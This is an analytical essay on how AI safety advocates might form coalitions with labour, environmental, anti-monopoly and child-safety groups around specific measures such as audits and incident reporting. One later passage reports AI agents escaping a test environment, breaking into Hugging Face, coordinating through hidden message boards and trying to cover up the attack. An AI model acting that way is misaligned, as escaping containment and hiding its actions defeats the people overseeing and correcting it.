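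In February 2026, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, announced a joint march with Pull the Plug. He wrote in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that most people in AI safety favored coalition protests in theory but had misgivings about real ones. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that most favored them even in theory, and said that many feared such alliances would backfire.

Another commenter objected that the field's main problem is getting people to understand the danger from superintelligence, because listeners tend to picture a much better chatbot instead. The commenter would be more willing to form a coalition if advocates had a politically feasible law that would help a lot and needed only votes. But the commenter thinks the measures that would help are drastic, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight AI chips or negotiating an international pause with China.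 These measures are realistic only if the people involved understand the danger fairly accurately, so the commenter considers talk about unrelated present harms mostly a distraction.

Both sides can cite the march. About 300 people attended at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told them that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Because he acknowledged these disagreements openly, the march was not a pure case of a conflationary alliance. But the crowd included picture-book illustrators who feared that AI would replace them, people who thought it was mostly good for making memes, and a musician who wanted licenses for legitimate uses. Such a licensing scheme could slow the use of AI without affecting the training of frontier models.

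Organizers can reduce the confusion by stating exactly what they want. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* accepts that some people will join because of data centers' water use, but the demand of the march it promotes is a conditional pause, and catastrophic risk is one of the stated reasons. Newcomers who hear those reasons may come to share them.

The commenter's objection matters more for some measures than for others. A voter can support compulsory outside testing without having a view on superintelligence. An international pause would have to survive changes of government and years of lobbying, which seems much harder if most of its supporters originally wanted something else. But explaining the danger first may not move people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomized study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction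 was the least effective at making them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The commenter could fairly answer that reading about extinction for a few minutes is not the same as understanding why it might happen.

### Party politics and the climate comparison

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong post, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people start to wonder how serious the asteroid can be. Safety advocates have to do some politics, such as arguing for treaties or limits on computing power, but the post asks them to give up "hobby politics", meaning their public opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East, because these make the whole field less credible to people who disagree.

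The advice is for individual advocates, but it is also relevant to coalitions, because people may judge safety advocates by their allies' other causes. The post's main evidence is climate change, which divided the parties even though campaigners' message was about as universal as possible. One reason was that threatened industries spent decades and billions portraying the issue as a left-wing hobby. The remedies also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists also took up many other causes, which persuaded skeptical Republicans that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

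On this account, discipline would have addressed only the last of the causes. Oil companies would still have spent their money, and people would still have opposed a carbon tax because it was a tax. AI safety rules also threaten rich companies and involve regulation, so keeping quiet about housing may achieve little. The post's advice to cultivate champions in both parties looks more useful, and it doesn't rule out a coalition that includes conservatives.

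Commenters disputed the post's view of politics. One considered the left a natural ally, and argued that safety-minded people who avoided it had ended up joining AI companies and helping them race. The post's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and so rejects the premise that it could transform the world. Another commenter pointed out that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, Farage's current party, support action on climate change, so voters' views don't follow party lines as closely as the post suggests.

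*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, applies the same worry to the moratorium. It argues that most people associate data centers with water and energy, so they will see the proposal as environmental policy, despite Sanders's talk of extinction when he announced it. Opponents such as David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, could then cite it as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism in disguise, and later proposals to control computing power would have to overcome that impression. According to the post, the best outcome is for the bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail. The post also acknowledges that a halt of six to twelve months might do some good by leaving important decisions to a better president.

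Job losses could also divide the parties, even without activists' involvement. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, points out that AI threatens office workers more than manual workers and junior staff more than senior staff. The people most exposed are therefore disproportionately young and urban, and more likely to vote Democratic. Republicans also have reasons to defend the technology, since it is spreading while they are in office and data centers create construction jobs they can boast about. He warns against counting on fears about jobs to produce support for strong AI regulation. This is a problem for supporters of a coalition, because messages about jobs did best in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. Opposition to data centers has so far crossed party lines, though Teirstein and Yoder report that some experts wonder how long that can last.

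### Credit for the wrong law

Even if the opposition stays bipartisan, it might reward politicians for the wrong measures. Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy AI regulation to prevent catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He fears that voters would consider the second candidate tougher on AI. A politician who has backed a ban can claim credit for acting on AI. Voters may then see rules for frontier models as an unnecessary second AI bill. They may even think the rules favor AI companies, because the companies could keep building.

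Masley adds that false beliefs about data centers make AI harder to take seriously. Someone convinced that each chatbot question wastes a shocking amount of water or power will find it hard to believe that the answer is worth much. People who think AI is useless have little reason to ask for rules to keep it from becoming too powerful.

He says he is very unsure about the argument from political credit, which rests on political commentary he has seen. He accepts that the public might get both kinds of law, but he doubts that voters think about AI enough to insist on the second kind once they have the first.

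Whether they would depends partly on what they are angry about. Masley concludes from a poll by the news site Heatmap that opponents mostly object to the buildings, since very few gave reasons resembling a concern for AI safety. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) instead treats the local fights as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance told Holzman that voters in her group's research were most opposed to data centers built specifically for AI. Her committee wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, so she has a stake in this finding. Even if she is right, a law about jobs may satisfy people who dislike AI because they worry about their jobs.

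Whether a ban helps safety regulation also depends on its design. A moratorium can serve as leverage, as Jacobin proposes, only if its supporters intend to ask for more. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez includes further demands, so a legislator who supports it has in effect promised to regulate models too. A county that permanently bans data centers has nothing left to trade for model regulation, and its ban doesn't commit anyone to pursuing it.

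A House committee vote fits Masley's worry fairly well. In July 2026 the committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make regulators charge large data centers for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Members of both parties could tell voters they had acted, though the bill does nothing about frontier models. But the vote does not show that the bill displaced a safety law, because nobody knows whether those 52 members would otherwise have supported mandatory testing.

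Masley says a national moratorium could prove him wrong if it were combined with export controls strict enough to limit China's ability to catch up. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez includes both a moratorium and export controls, but Transformer gives it virtually no chance of becoming law.

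## The case for agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Masley and Leicht worry about what happens to safety advocates inside a movement with other aims. People who favor agreeing only on measures think advocates can avoid joining such a movement. Advocates would choose a particular measure, such as a rule requiring outside audits of AI companies, and work with anyone who backs it. Each group would keep its own organization, name and reasons. The groups could part once the measure passes or fails, and two that worked together on audits might oppose each other on data centers.

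Politicians are used to supporting the same measure for different reasons. In September 2026, two members of Congress from neighboring Texas districts spoke at the same Washington summit on regulating AI, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democrat, wanted to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a Republican, feared unemployment and said that God had given people dominion over the planet, so technology should be their tool. They could vote for the same bill without either changing the other's mind.

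### Agreement on the result

Legal scholars call agreement on measures without agreement on reasons an incompletely theorized agreement. The term comes from the American law professor Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific.

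Suppose three judges must decide whether a prosecutor can use a confession that the police beat out of a suspect. One judge excludes it because people will say anything to stop a beating. Another thinks the state must never treat a person that way, even if the confession is true. The third wants to remove the police's incentive to do it again. They can write a joint opinion saying that courts do not admit coerced confessions, without saying why. If they first had to agree on what criminal trials are for, they might never decide the case. Sunstein regards such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect.

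Sunstein's later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. People need the abstract kind to write a constitution and the particular kind to live under it. "AI should be safe" is an abstract phrase, so it invites the confusion that Critch describes in conflationary alliances. "Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours" is a particular practice, which people can support for different reasons while knowing that their reasons differ.

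### The application to AI policy

Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), two years before Futerman's essay. They proposed that the AI ethics and AI safety camps work together on selected policies while keeping their different outlooks.

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called for researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the two labels conflate four matters on which people can differ by degrees: the capabilities of the AI systems in question, their impacts, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Researchers in opposite camps might therefore disagree on fewer points than they think.

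Stix and Maas set two conditions for putting a disagreement aside. The disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because people lack time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to address. One example they give is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people would support this to protect vulnerable groups from abuse or to hinder criminals, and others because they fear the open release of far more advanced systems. Stix and Maas also suggest measures against AI-generated disinformation and rules for military AI, on which they say the two camps had already worked together for years.

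The authors acknowledge that others might dispute both the urgency and the intractability. Urgency is easier to defend in 2026, after what The National describes as a series of incidents in which models escaped their testing facilities and compromised other systems. But such incidents also weaken the case for intractability, because if evidence of dangerous behavior is accumulating, safety advocates have more reason to argue about the danger instead of setting the argument aside.

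Stix and Maas illustrate the value of unity with the scientists who opposed missile defense systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists remained in close agreement on concrete policy goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Stix and Maas contrast them with nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrels in the early 2000s may have reduced their political influence. Both examples involve experts, who can meet and negotiate a common position fairly easily. Hundreds of local groups fighting data centers would find it much harder to negotiate one with PauseAI.

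Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement can be brittle, because people who skip the argument about reasons may not know where their agreement ends. It is also a stopgap, and two groups that hurry to agree on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Worst of all, they may agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and so give up the argument about principles without getting a policy in return. Stix and Maas therefore advise groups to agree on something as concrete as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

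### A more stable kind of agreement

In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) argued that a society's basic institutions cannot be stable if they rest only on self-interest or group interest. He called such an arrangement a modus vivendi, a truce that depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". For example, if Catholics and Protestants in a sixteenth-century town tolerate each other only because neither can win, the truce will probably end once one side becomes strong enough to win.

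In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious and philosophical outlooks endorse the same principles, each for reasons found in their own outlook. For example, a Catholic tolerates her Protestant neighbor because she believes, as a Catholic, that nobody should force another person's faith, so she will go on tolerating him even when her side gains power. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* describes this as citizens fitting a shared conception of justice into their broader beliefs.

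An overlapping consensus is therefore more stable than an incompletely theorized agreement. Parties to the latter may also have sincere moral reasons, so it need not be a mere truce, but they have agreed only on a particular outcome and have no shared principle to apply to a new case. However, an overlapping consensus is much harder to reach. Rawls was thinking about stability across generations, and a campaign for an audit law needs less stability than that.

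Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, questions Rawls's assumption that people who reason from self-interest cannot moderate their demands or cooperate. For example, lobbying groups that expect to need each other again next year have a selfish reason to keep a bargain.

Some of AI's critics have tried to agree on a principle. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for "keeping humans in charge" of AI, and its signatories include the Institute for Family Studies, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. The principle closely resembles an overlapping consensus, since a Christian could derive it from human dominion over creation, a union from the dignity of work, and a safety advocate from the danger of losing control. But "in charge" may be as ambiguous as "safe". To a union it could mean that a nurse can overrule a software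 recommendation, while PauseAI presumably wants to be sure that no system can escape human control. A company could give nurses that power and still go on training dangerous models.

### Narrow organizations and Encode

Leicht's alternative to a movement fits well with agreement on measures. He wants a mix of organizations that each credibly represent one constituency, such as workers on job losses or artists on copyright. He thinks narrow groups are harder to capture, and that their mistakes will do less harm to safety experts if the public does not see them mainly as safety groups. They can still apply political pressure when a particular bill comes up. Leicht's example is Encode, which he says made progress by combining its identity as a youth organization with work on legislation about child sexual abuse material.

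Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. By August 2026, Encode listed several successes. It had formally sponsored California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to be transparent about their safety measures and protects employees who report risks. It had helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits. It also claimed a part in the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes deepfake pornography a crime, and said it had built the coalition that defeated attempts in Congress to block state AI laws.

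Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* confirms that the California, New York and federal bills became law. Encode's share of the credit is harder to establish, because advocacy groups may overstate their influence. But even a modest share of the credit for three state laws on frontier models would be a better record than most safety groups have.

But Encode is no longer much like the group Leicht described. Its mission statement now mentions bioweapons and AI that could "entirely escape human control", as well as harm to children. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that signed the declaration and organized the September summit, so an opponent could quickly find ties to the safety field. Its origins as a youth group also didn't protect it from hostile attention. 80,000 Hours' *Sneha Revanur on how a small team helped pass America's AI safety* (2026)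 recounts how OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home in 2025.

The same interview page describes Encode as leading a coalition of "family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors, and AI safety researchers". The narrow constituencies are Encode's partners, and Encode looks for bills they can all support. Its record is therefore better evidence for the value of agreeing on measures than for the value of narrow organizations.

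Encode's successes with these bills do not show that the same allies could pass strict liability or a limit on training. Calvin has said that transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting improve safety "without meaningfully increasing restriction". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to an NBC 5 Chicago report that Encode reposted. Economists call this kind of alliance between campaigners and businesses "Baptists and bootleggers". Company support makes a bill easier to pass, but it may also mean that the bill requires little of the companies.

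### Five measures and the groups that might back them

Illinois legislators gave various reasons for regulating AI, and they didn't have to rank them before voting on the law. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen wanted safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe", and also mentioned fraud and election interference. Representative Daniel Didech spoke of an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility.

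The table applies the same approach to five measures. "Yes" means at least some people or organizations in the group have publicly backed such a measure. "Likely" is an inference from what the group wants.

| Group | Audits | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection | Developer liability | Data center moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety advocates | Yes: outsiders can look for dangerous abilities | Yes: early warning | Yes: staff may see dangers first | Yes: recklessness costs money | Split: may slow training or only move it |
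| Residents and environmental groups | Little at stake unless audits cover power and water | Little at stake | Likely: staff could report pollution | Likely, for local damage | Yes: bills, water, noise, emissions |
| Unions | Likely: checks on workplace systems | Likely: news of failures at work | Likely: protects employees | Likely: compensation for harmed workers | Split: building trades want the jobs |
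| Artists | Likely, if audits cover training data | Little at stake | Likely: staff could reveal copying | Yes: payment for use of their work | Unclear |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Likely: tests of chatbots | Likely: news of harm to children | Likely: staff could reveal known harms | Yes: accountability for harm to children | Little at stake |
| Critics of corporate power | Likely: outside scrutiny | Yes: companies must disclose | Likely: less secrecy | Likely: companies pay for damage | Yes, for some: leverage over owners |
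| Religious and populist conservatives | Likely, for children's products | Likely: less trust in Silicon Valley | Likely: same reason | Yes: harm to children | Split: local control against construction jobs |

Less obviously, some critics of corporate power also support incident reporting. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, backed the RAISE Act and celebrated its signing as a victory over "Big Tech AI Bullying". It gave parents much of the credit and described the opposition as technology companies' political money.

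None of these groups has a strong reason to oppose audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protection, but few supporters outside the safety field would make any of them a priority. The retired electrician in Michigan is unlikely to vote out a legislator for opposing audits. He might do so over a data center, but safety advocates are divided over a data center moratorium. Parents, artists and conservatives care a lot about liability. It would not help after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, but safety advocates can support it too.

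So a safety group that sticks to shared measures may get many endorsements but few votes. To win the electrician's active help, it would probably have to offer something in return, such as support for a rule on electricity rates. Each such bargain would still be limited, but a long series of them would start to resemble a broad coalition.

Groups that back the same kind of measure may also want different versions of it. Steptoe (2026), a law firm, lists California bills that would require independent audits of companion chatbots for dangers to children, while the Illinois audits cover frontier companies' safety practices. A campaign for "AI audits" could mean either, so its demand is not yet a measure in the sense Stix and Maas recommend.

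Judging measures one at a time lets safety advocates refuse a popular idea they think would backfire. For example, the moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would require government approval before AI products are released. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that barriers to release would help, partly because outsiders learn less about unreleased models, which Leicht also warns about. In an article Encode reposted, she said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. An advocate who agrees with her can support the audits and oppose the approval rule, which would be awkward for a member of a coalition committed to both.

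### Interpretation, enforcement and amendment

A law still has to work after it passes. Suppose the coerced confession in the example of the three judges led the police to the murder weapon. The judges' agreement about the confession doesn't settle whether to admit the weapon. The judge who excluded the confession as unreliable may admit the weapon, because the knife is just as real however the police found it, but the judge who wants to deter beatings will exclude it.

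Incident reporting could cause a similar dispute. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm. A parent might expect a report when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, while a safety advocate may be thinking of a model that breaks out of a test environment. An agency that has to read thousands of reports about chatbots could miss the one about the escaped model. But if it counts only escapes, the parents may feel that their allies used them.

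It would help if a bill specified what counts as an incident, who must report it and which agency reads the report. Working out these details will sometimes reveal that the groups never agreed, which is disappointing but better to discover before the vote than afterward. But precise rules can become outdated, as Leicht warns about thresholds for computing power. Duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers should last longer, because they depend less on how companies build their models.

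Enforcement is a bigger problem for allies who plan to separate once a bill is signed. Illinois can fine a company $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but officials have to find the violations and be willing to act on them. The companies will still have lobbyists after the governor signs the bill. If the coalition breaks up at that point, safety advocates would have to press for enforcement largely alone, with the same small numbers that led them to seek allies.

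Legislators can also change the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Tech Oversight Project celebrated the next day. The amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026, largely aligned New York's law with California's. The two had differed markedly in their definitions, obligations and penalties. The alliance's members had declared victory before the final wording was law, though this doesn't show that the alliance failed or that its members disliked the change.

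The campaign to protect state AI laws faces a similar risk. In Massachusetts, more than 3,800 voters signed a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan not to cosponsor a federal ban on such laws. Its backers included Encode, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and a local chapter of Indivisible. In statements that Encode reposted, Demand Progress cited chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, while the Indivisible organizer cited deepfakes, data breaches and election interference. Public Citizen's co-president objected that modest federal rules would soon become outdated.

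Allies can agree fairly easily to oppose a bill, because they don't have to write one of their own. But if Congress added strict protections for children to the ban, someone who signed only because of chatbots might accept it, even if it also canceled the state audits of frontier models. Someone who expects any federal rule to become outdated would still object. Safety advocates therefore need to know their allies' reasons, even if they don't share them, to predict who will remain opposed when the other side offers concessions.

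## What labor, environmental and anti-monopoly groups want

Most of the groups that safety advocates might ally with had their own program before they were asked about extinction risk. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, helped launch a People's AI Action Plan, backed by more than 90 organizations, to counter the AI plan that the Trump administration was about to publish. Supporters include the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, Friends of the Earth, Mothers Against Media Addiction, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

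In their shared mission statement, the groups ask for stable jobs, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. The statement doesn't name any bills. The AI Now Institute left concrete proposals to the members' separate work, so a union and a climate group could both sign without deciding whose demands come first. The statement doesn't mention catastrophe either, and neither Encode nor PauseAI is listed as a member. But Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project are, and both have taken Encode's side in fights over state AI laws, evidently without needing to share its fears.

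The two camps also hear the same objection. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, predicted that the White House would answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?" People who propose a pause in AI development get that reply too.

### Corporate power as the main danger

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argued in a July 2026 essay, republished on Schneier on Security, that data centers are a good place to start opposing AI companies but that the opposition should not stop there. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers this year. The market for business software alone is about twice that, and they think AI companies want to capture it along with design, management, legal services and eventually teaching and medicine.

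They also doubt that residents can stop the projects that matter most. Local campaigns tend to defeat speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build.

Schneier and his co-author call the companies' concentrated wealth and power "the greatest existential risk facing society today". Safety advocates use "existential risk" for something else, so this is another phrase that could hide a disagreement. The essay proposes a tax on AI computation, state regulation, public financing of election campaigns, and "Public AI", meaning systems developed under public control for public benefit. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* proposes more traditional remedies,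 which would stop dominant firms from controlling several stages of the AI business, make them offer computing power to others on fair terms, and let customers move their data to a competitor.

Safety advocates could support the tax because it would make training more expensive, although companies spending this much might just pay it. The other remedies would be harder for them to support. Fair access to computing power could allow more companies to train frontier models, which would intensify the race they already fear. Many AI researchers want the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown with governments, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). But an anti-monopoly lawyer could see an agreement among the biggest firms to hold back their products as much like a cartel.

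The AI Now Institute and safety advocates also disagree about whether the data center boom reflects real demand. AI Now's *The Problem of Data Centers* describes the construction as speculation on unproven demand. It cites an estimate that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the construction profitable. It adds that the few states that have checked lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales tax exemptions for data centers. Its demands include an end to such subsidies, protection for electricity customers, limits on water use and noise, and local or state moratoriums. Safety advocates who favor a moratorium do so for nearly the opposite reason, because they expect the chips to produce dangerously capable AI. If a crash proved the institute right, frontier development would probably slow for lack of money, but many legislators might conclude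 that AI no longer needed regulating.

### Extinction warnings as advertising

Some critics of corporate power go further and suspect that warnings about extinction help the companies. One of their claims is that the warnings work as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful and therefore worth investing in. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this argument in 2023, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". Others use Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds the hype it objects to. Schneier and Nathan Sanders apply the idea to a New York congressional primary in which committees linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the safety debate. In their view, both companies profit from the belief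 that controlling their products is the world's most important problem.

The other claim is that the warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes an early version of this claim from Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal. She objected that waiting for a threat to everyone, including the most privileged, implies that threats to poor and marginalized people don't matter yet.

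Events in the summer of 2026 were a hard test of both claims. In July a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through hidden message boards, where they planned the attack and tried to cover it up. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and its rival were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

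The best-known critics mostly didn't change their views. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google pushed her out in a dispute over her research, refused a request to debunk one account of the Hugging Face attack. She said she hadn't spent decades on research to explain that the Cookie Monster wasn't real. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*, she also thinks politicians are writing bad bills based on company press releases. By about December, in an interview summarized in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she was warning that talk of autonomous machines and national security draws attention away from discrimination and corporate power. Bender, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to "how expertise is being constructed", with the press deferring to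 people in the industry.

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as if it had goals, but he thinks they are wrong to treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

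Other critics made partial concessions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but still takes the escapes seriously. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* scorns the prophecies but welcomes the growing number of lawmakers discussing regulation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, which mostly works on democracy and civil liberties, went furthest, asking in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) for an investigation that would lead to meaningful rules.

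The advertising claim fits these events poorly. NPR reports that outside researchers found more escapes, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. A company that thought such incidents were good publicity would presumably have announced them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the warnings invited hearings and pauses just as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning can also be true even if it impresses investors. Seymour may be right about thermostats, but the agents planned a break-in and a cover-up, and legislators can regulate that behavior without deciding whether the agents had goals in his sense.

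None of this supports Hubinger's 10 percent, which is a guess. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, a longtime skeptic of the industry's claims, whose position seems about right. He says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he finds Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

The Contrarian's best argument holds whether or not the danger is real. It calls superintelligence an "accountability sink" because the more people discuss what a machine might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do. Saying "the agents escaped" makes OpenAI look better than saying "we failed to contain them". Safety advocates can answer this objection by insisting that the company be held liable. Experiments are needed to test whether discussing superintelligence does distract people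 from its makers' choices.

The suspicion persists even among groups that have worked with safety advocates. Pull the Plug marched through London with PauseAI UK in February, but in October it published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) on its website. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* begins by telling readers not to believe the "criti-hype" about extinction, and it treats extinction warnings, PauseAI's central message, as free publicity for AI companies. Jones is a freelance writer, so his article may not reflect the group's policy.

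### Construction jobs and office jobs

The unions' disagreement is about work. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides of the data center backlash. Blue-collar workers have reason to support data centers, which provide much of their work in some areas. Officials quoted in Levy (2026), *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, say data centers provide at least 40 percent of union construction workers' hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington area. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was putting together a class of more than 200.

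The companies have courted these unions. On March 11, 2026, Sam Altman and Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), announced a partnership to train construction workers. In the announcement (NABTU, 2026), Altman says that union workers "are laying the foundation for the AI economy", and the two organizations commit to engage with each other on "policy development" and "project entitlement", which means permits. The announcement contains nothing about how companies should use AI or what its dangers might be. Microsoft expanded its own partnership with NABTU in April, and Meta announced one in August. McGarvey told Axios that residents are more comfortable with a project when respected people from their own community speak up for it (*Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026).

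The unions have used this influence in state legislatures. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) reports that union opposition helped defeat data center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to her bill to win the unions over, but they still opposed it, and she withdrew it. Unions in Maine supported a bill to study data centers until legislators added a temporary ban, which the governor vetoed. *Data Centers and Building Trades* (Chief Organizer, 2026) doubts that this is a real split in labor, because the building trades are a small part of the movement and candidates in both parties now question data centers. That may be true of elections, but Kipp said her bill could never have passed without labor's support.

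Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". Seymour attributes much the same reasoning to the founders of AI companies, who say that if careful people don't build the technology, reckless ones will.

White-collar and creative workers have more to fear from AI, but their unions are less united than Jacobin's description suggests. About half a dozen union leaders stood with Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders explicitly supported a slowdown. Of those two unions, only National Nurses United has formally endorsed the bill. The American Association of University Professors endorsed it too, but the teachers' federation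 it belongs to did not. The federation's president, Randi Weingarten, said she was deferring to the AFL-CIO.

In June the AFL-CIO's convention adopted a resolution that both sides could vote for. It demands union labor on data centers, fair payment by companies for energy and water, protection for intellectual property, and disclosure when employers use AI in hiring. *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that leaders at the convention also made clear that they don't support a moratorium. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants said the resolution fell short. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, calls the movement "anti-greed" and says it isn't against technology. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports that Shuler cited a survey of 1,200 workers in which 95 percent wanted people to make decisions about hiring,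 firing and pay. An employer could meet all these demands and still use a dangerous model for other work.

### The price of a settlement

For each group, the table lists a concession that would probably satisfy it, judging by what it has asked for, and the concession's likely effect on frontier models.

| Group | Probable price | Effect on frontier development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building trades | Union labor agreements, apprenticeships, a steady supply of projects | None, or faster construction |
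| Nurses, teachers and office workers | A say over AI at work, human decisions about jobs, disclosure of monitoring | Very little |
| Writers, actors and artists | Consent, payment and control over digital copies of themselves | Higher data costs, which rich companies can pay |
| Environmental groups and residents | Clean power, limits on water and noise, companies paying for the grid | Some cost and delay |
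| Anti-monopoly groups | Separation of the biggest firms' businesses, fair access to computing power | Uncertain: weaker giants, but perhaps more competitors |
| Critics of present harms | Liability, checks for discrimination, openness about automated decisions | Little, unless the rules also cover training |

Most of these settlements would not restrict frontier development, and the easiest to reach is already under way. NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* reports that NABTU secured an agreement for a Michigan data center, which Governor Gretchen Whitmer said would bring 2,500 construction jobs. A union with such an agreement loses work if anyone stops the project.

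No obvious concession would satisfy some opponents. Truthout's *Everybody Hates Data Centers* describes the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's fight against a data center next to Big Woods, a natural area in western New York where the Seneca fear that noise would drive away the animals. A different site would presumably meet that objection, but Krystal Two Bulls of Honor the Earth, an Indigenous group, objects to military and surveillance uses of AI and wants to resist "the entirety of the AI infrastructure". Graduate employees fighting a data center near the University of Michigan use the slogan "AI is not inevitable". People like these might remain allies of safety advocates even after disputes over electricity bills are settled.

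A settlement over money could even create new supporters for AI, because a voter who received a yearly check from AI profits would have a reason to oppose a pause. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, by Precariat Musings, proposes shorter working weeks, windfall taxes, data dividends and partial public ownership, and assumes that the technology will go ahead.

### What safety advocates can offer

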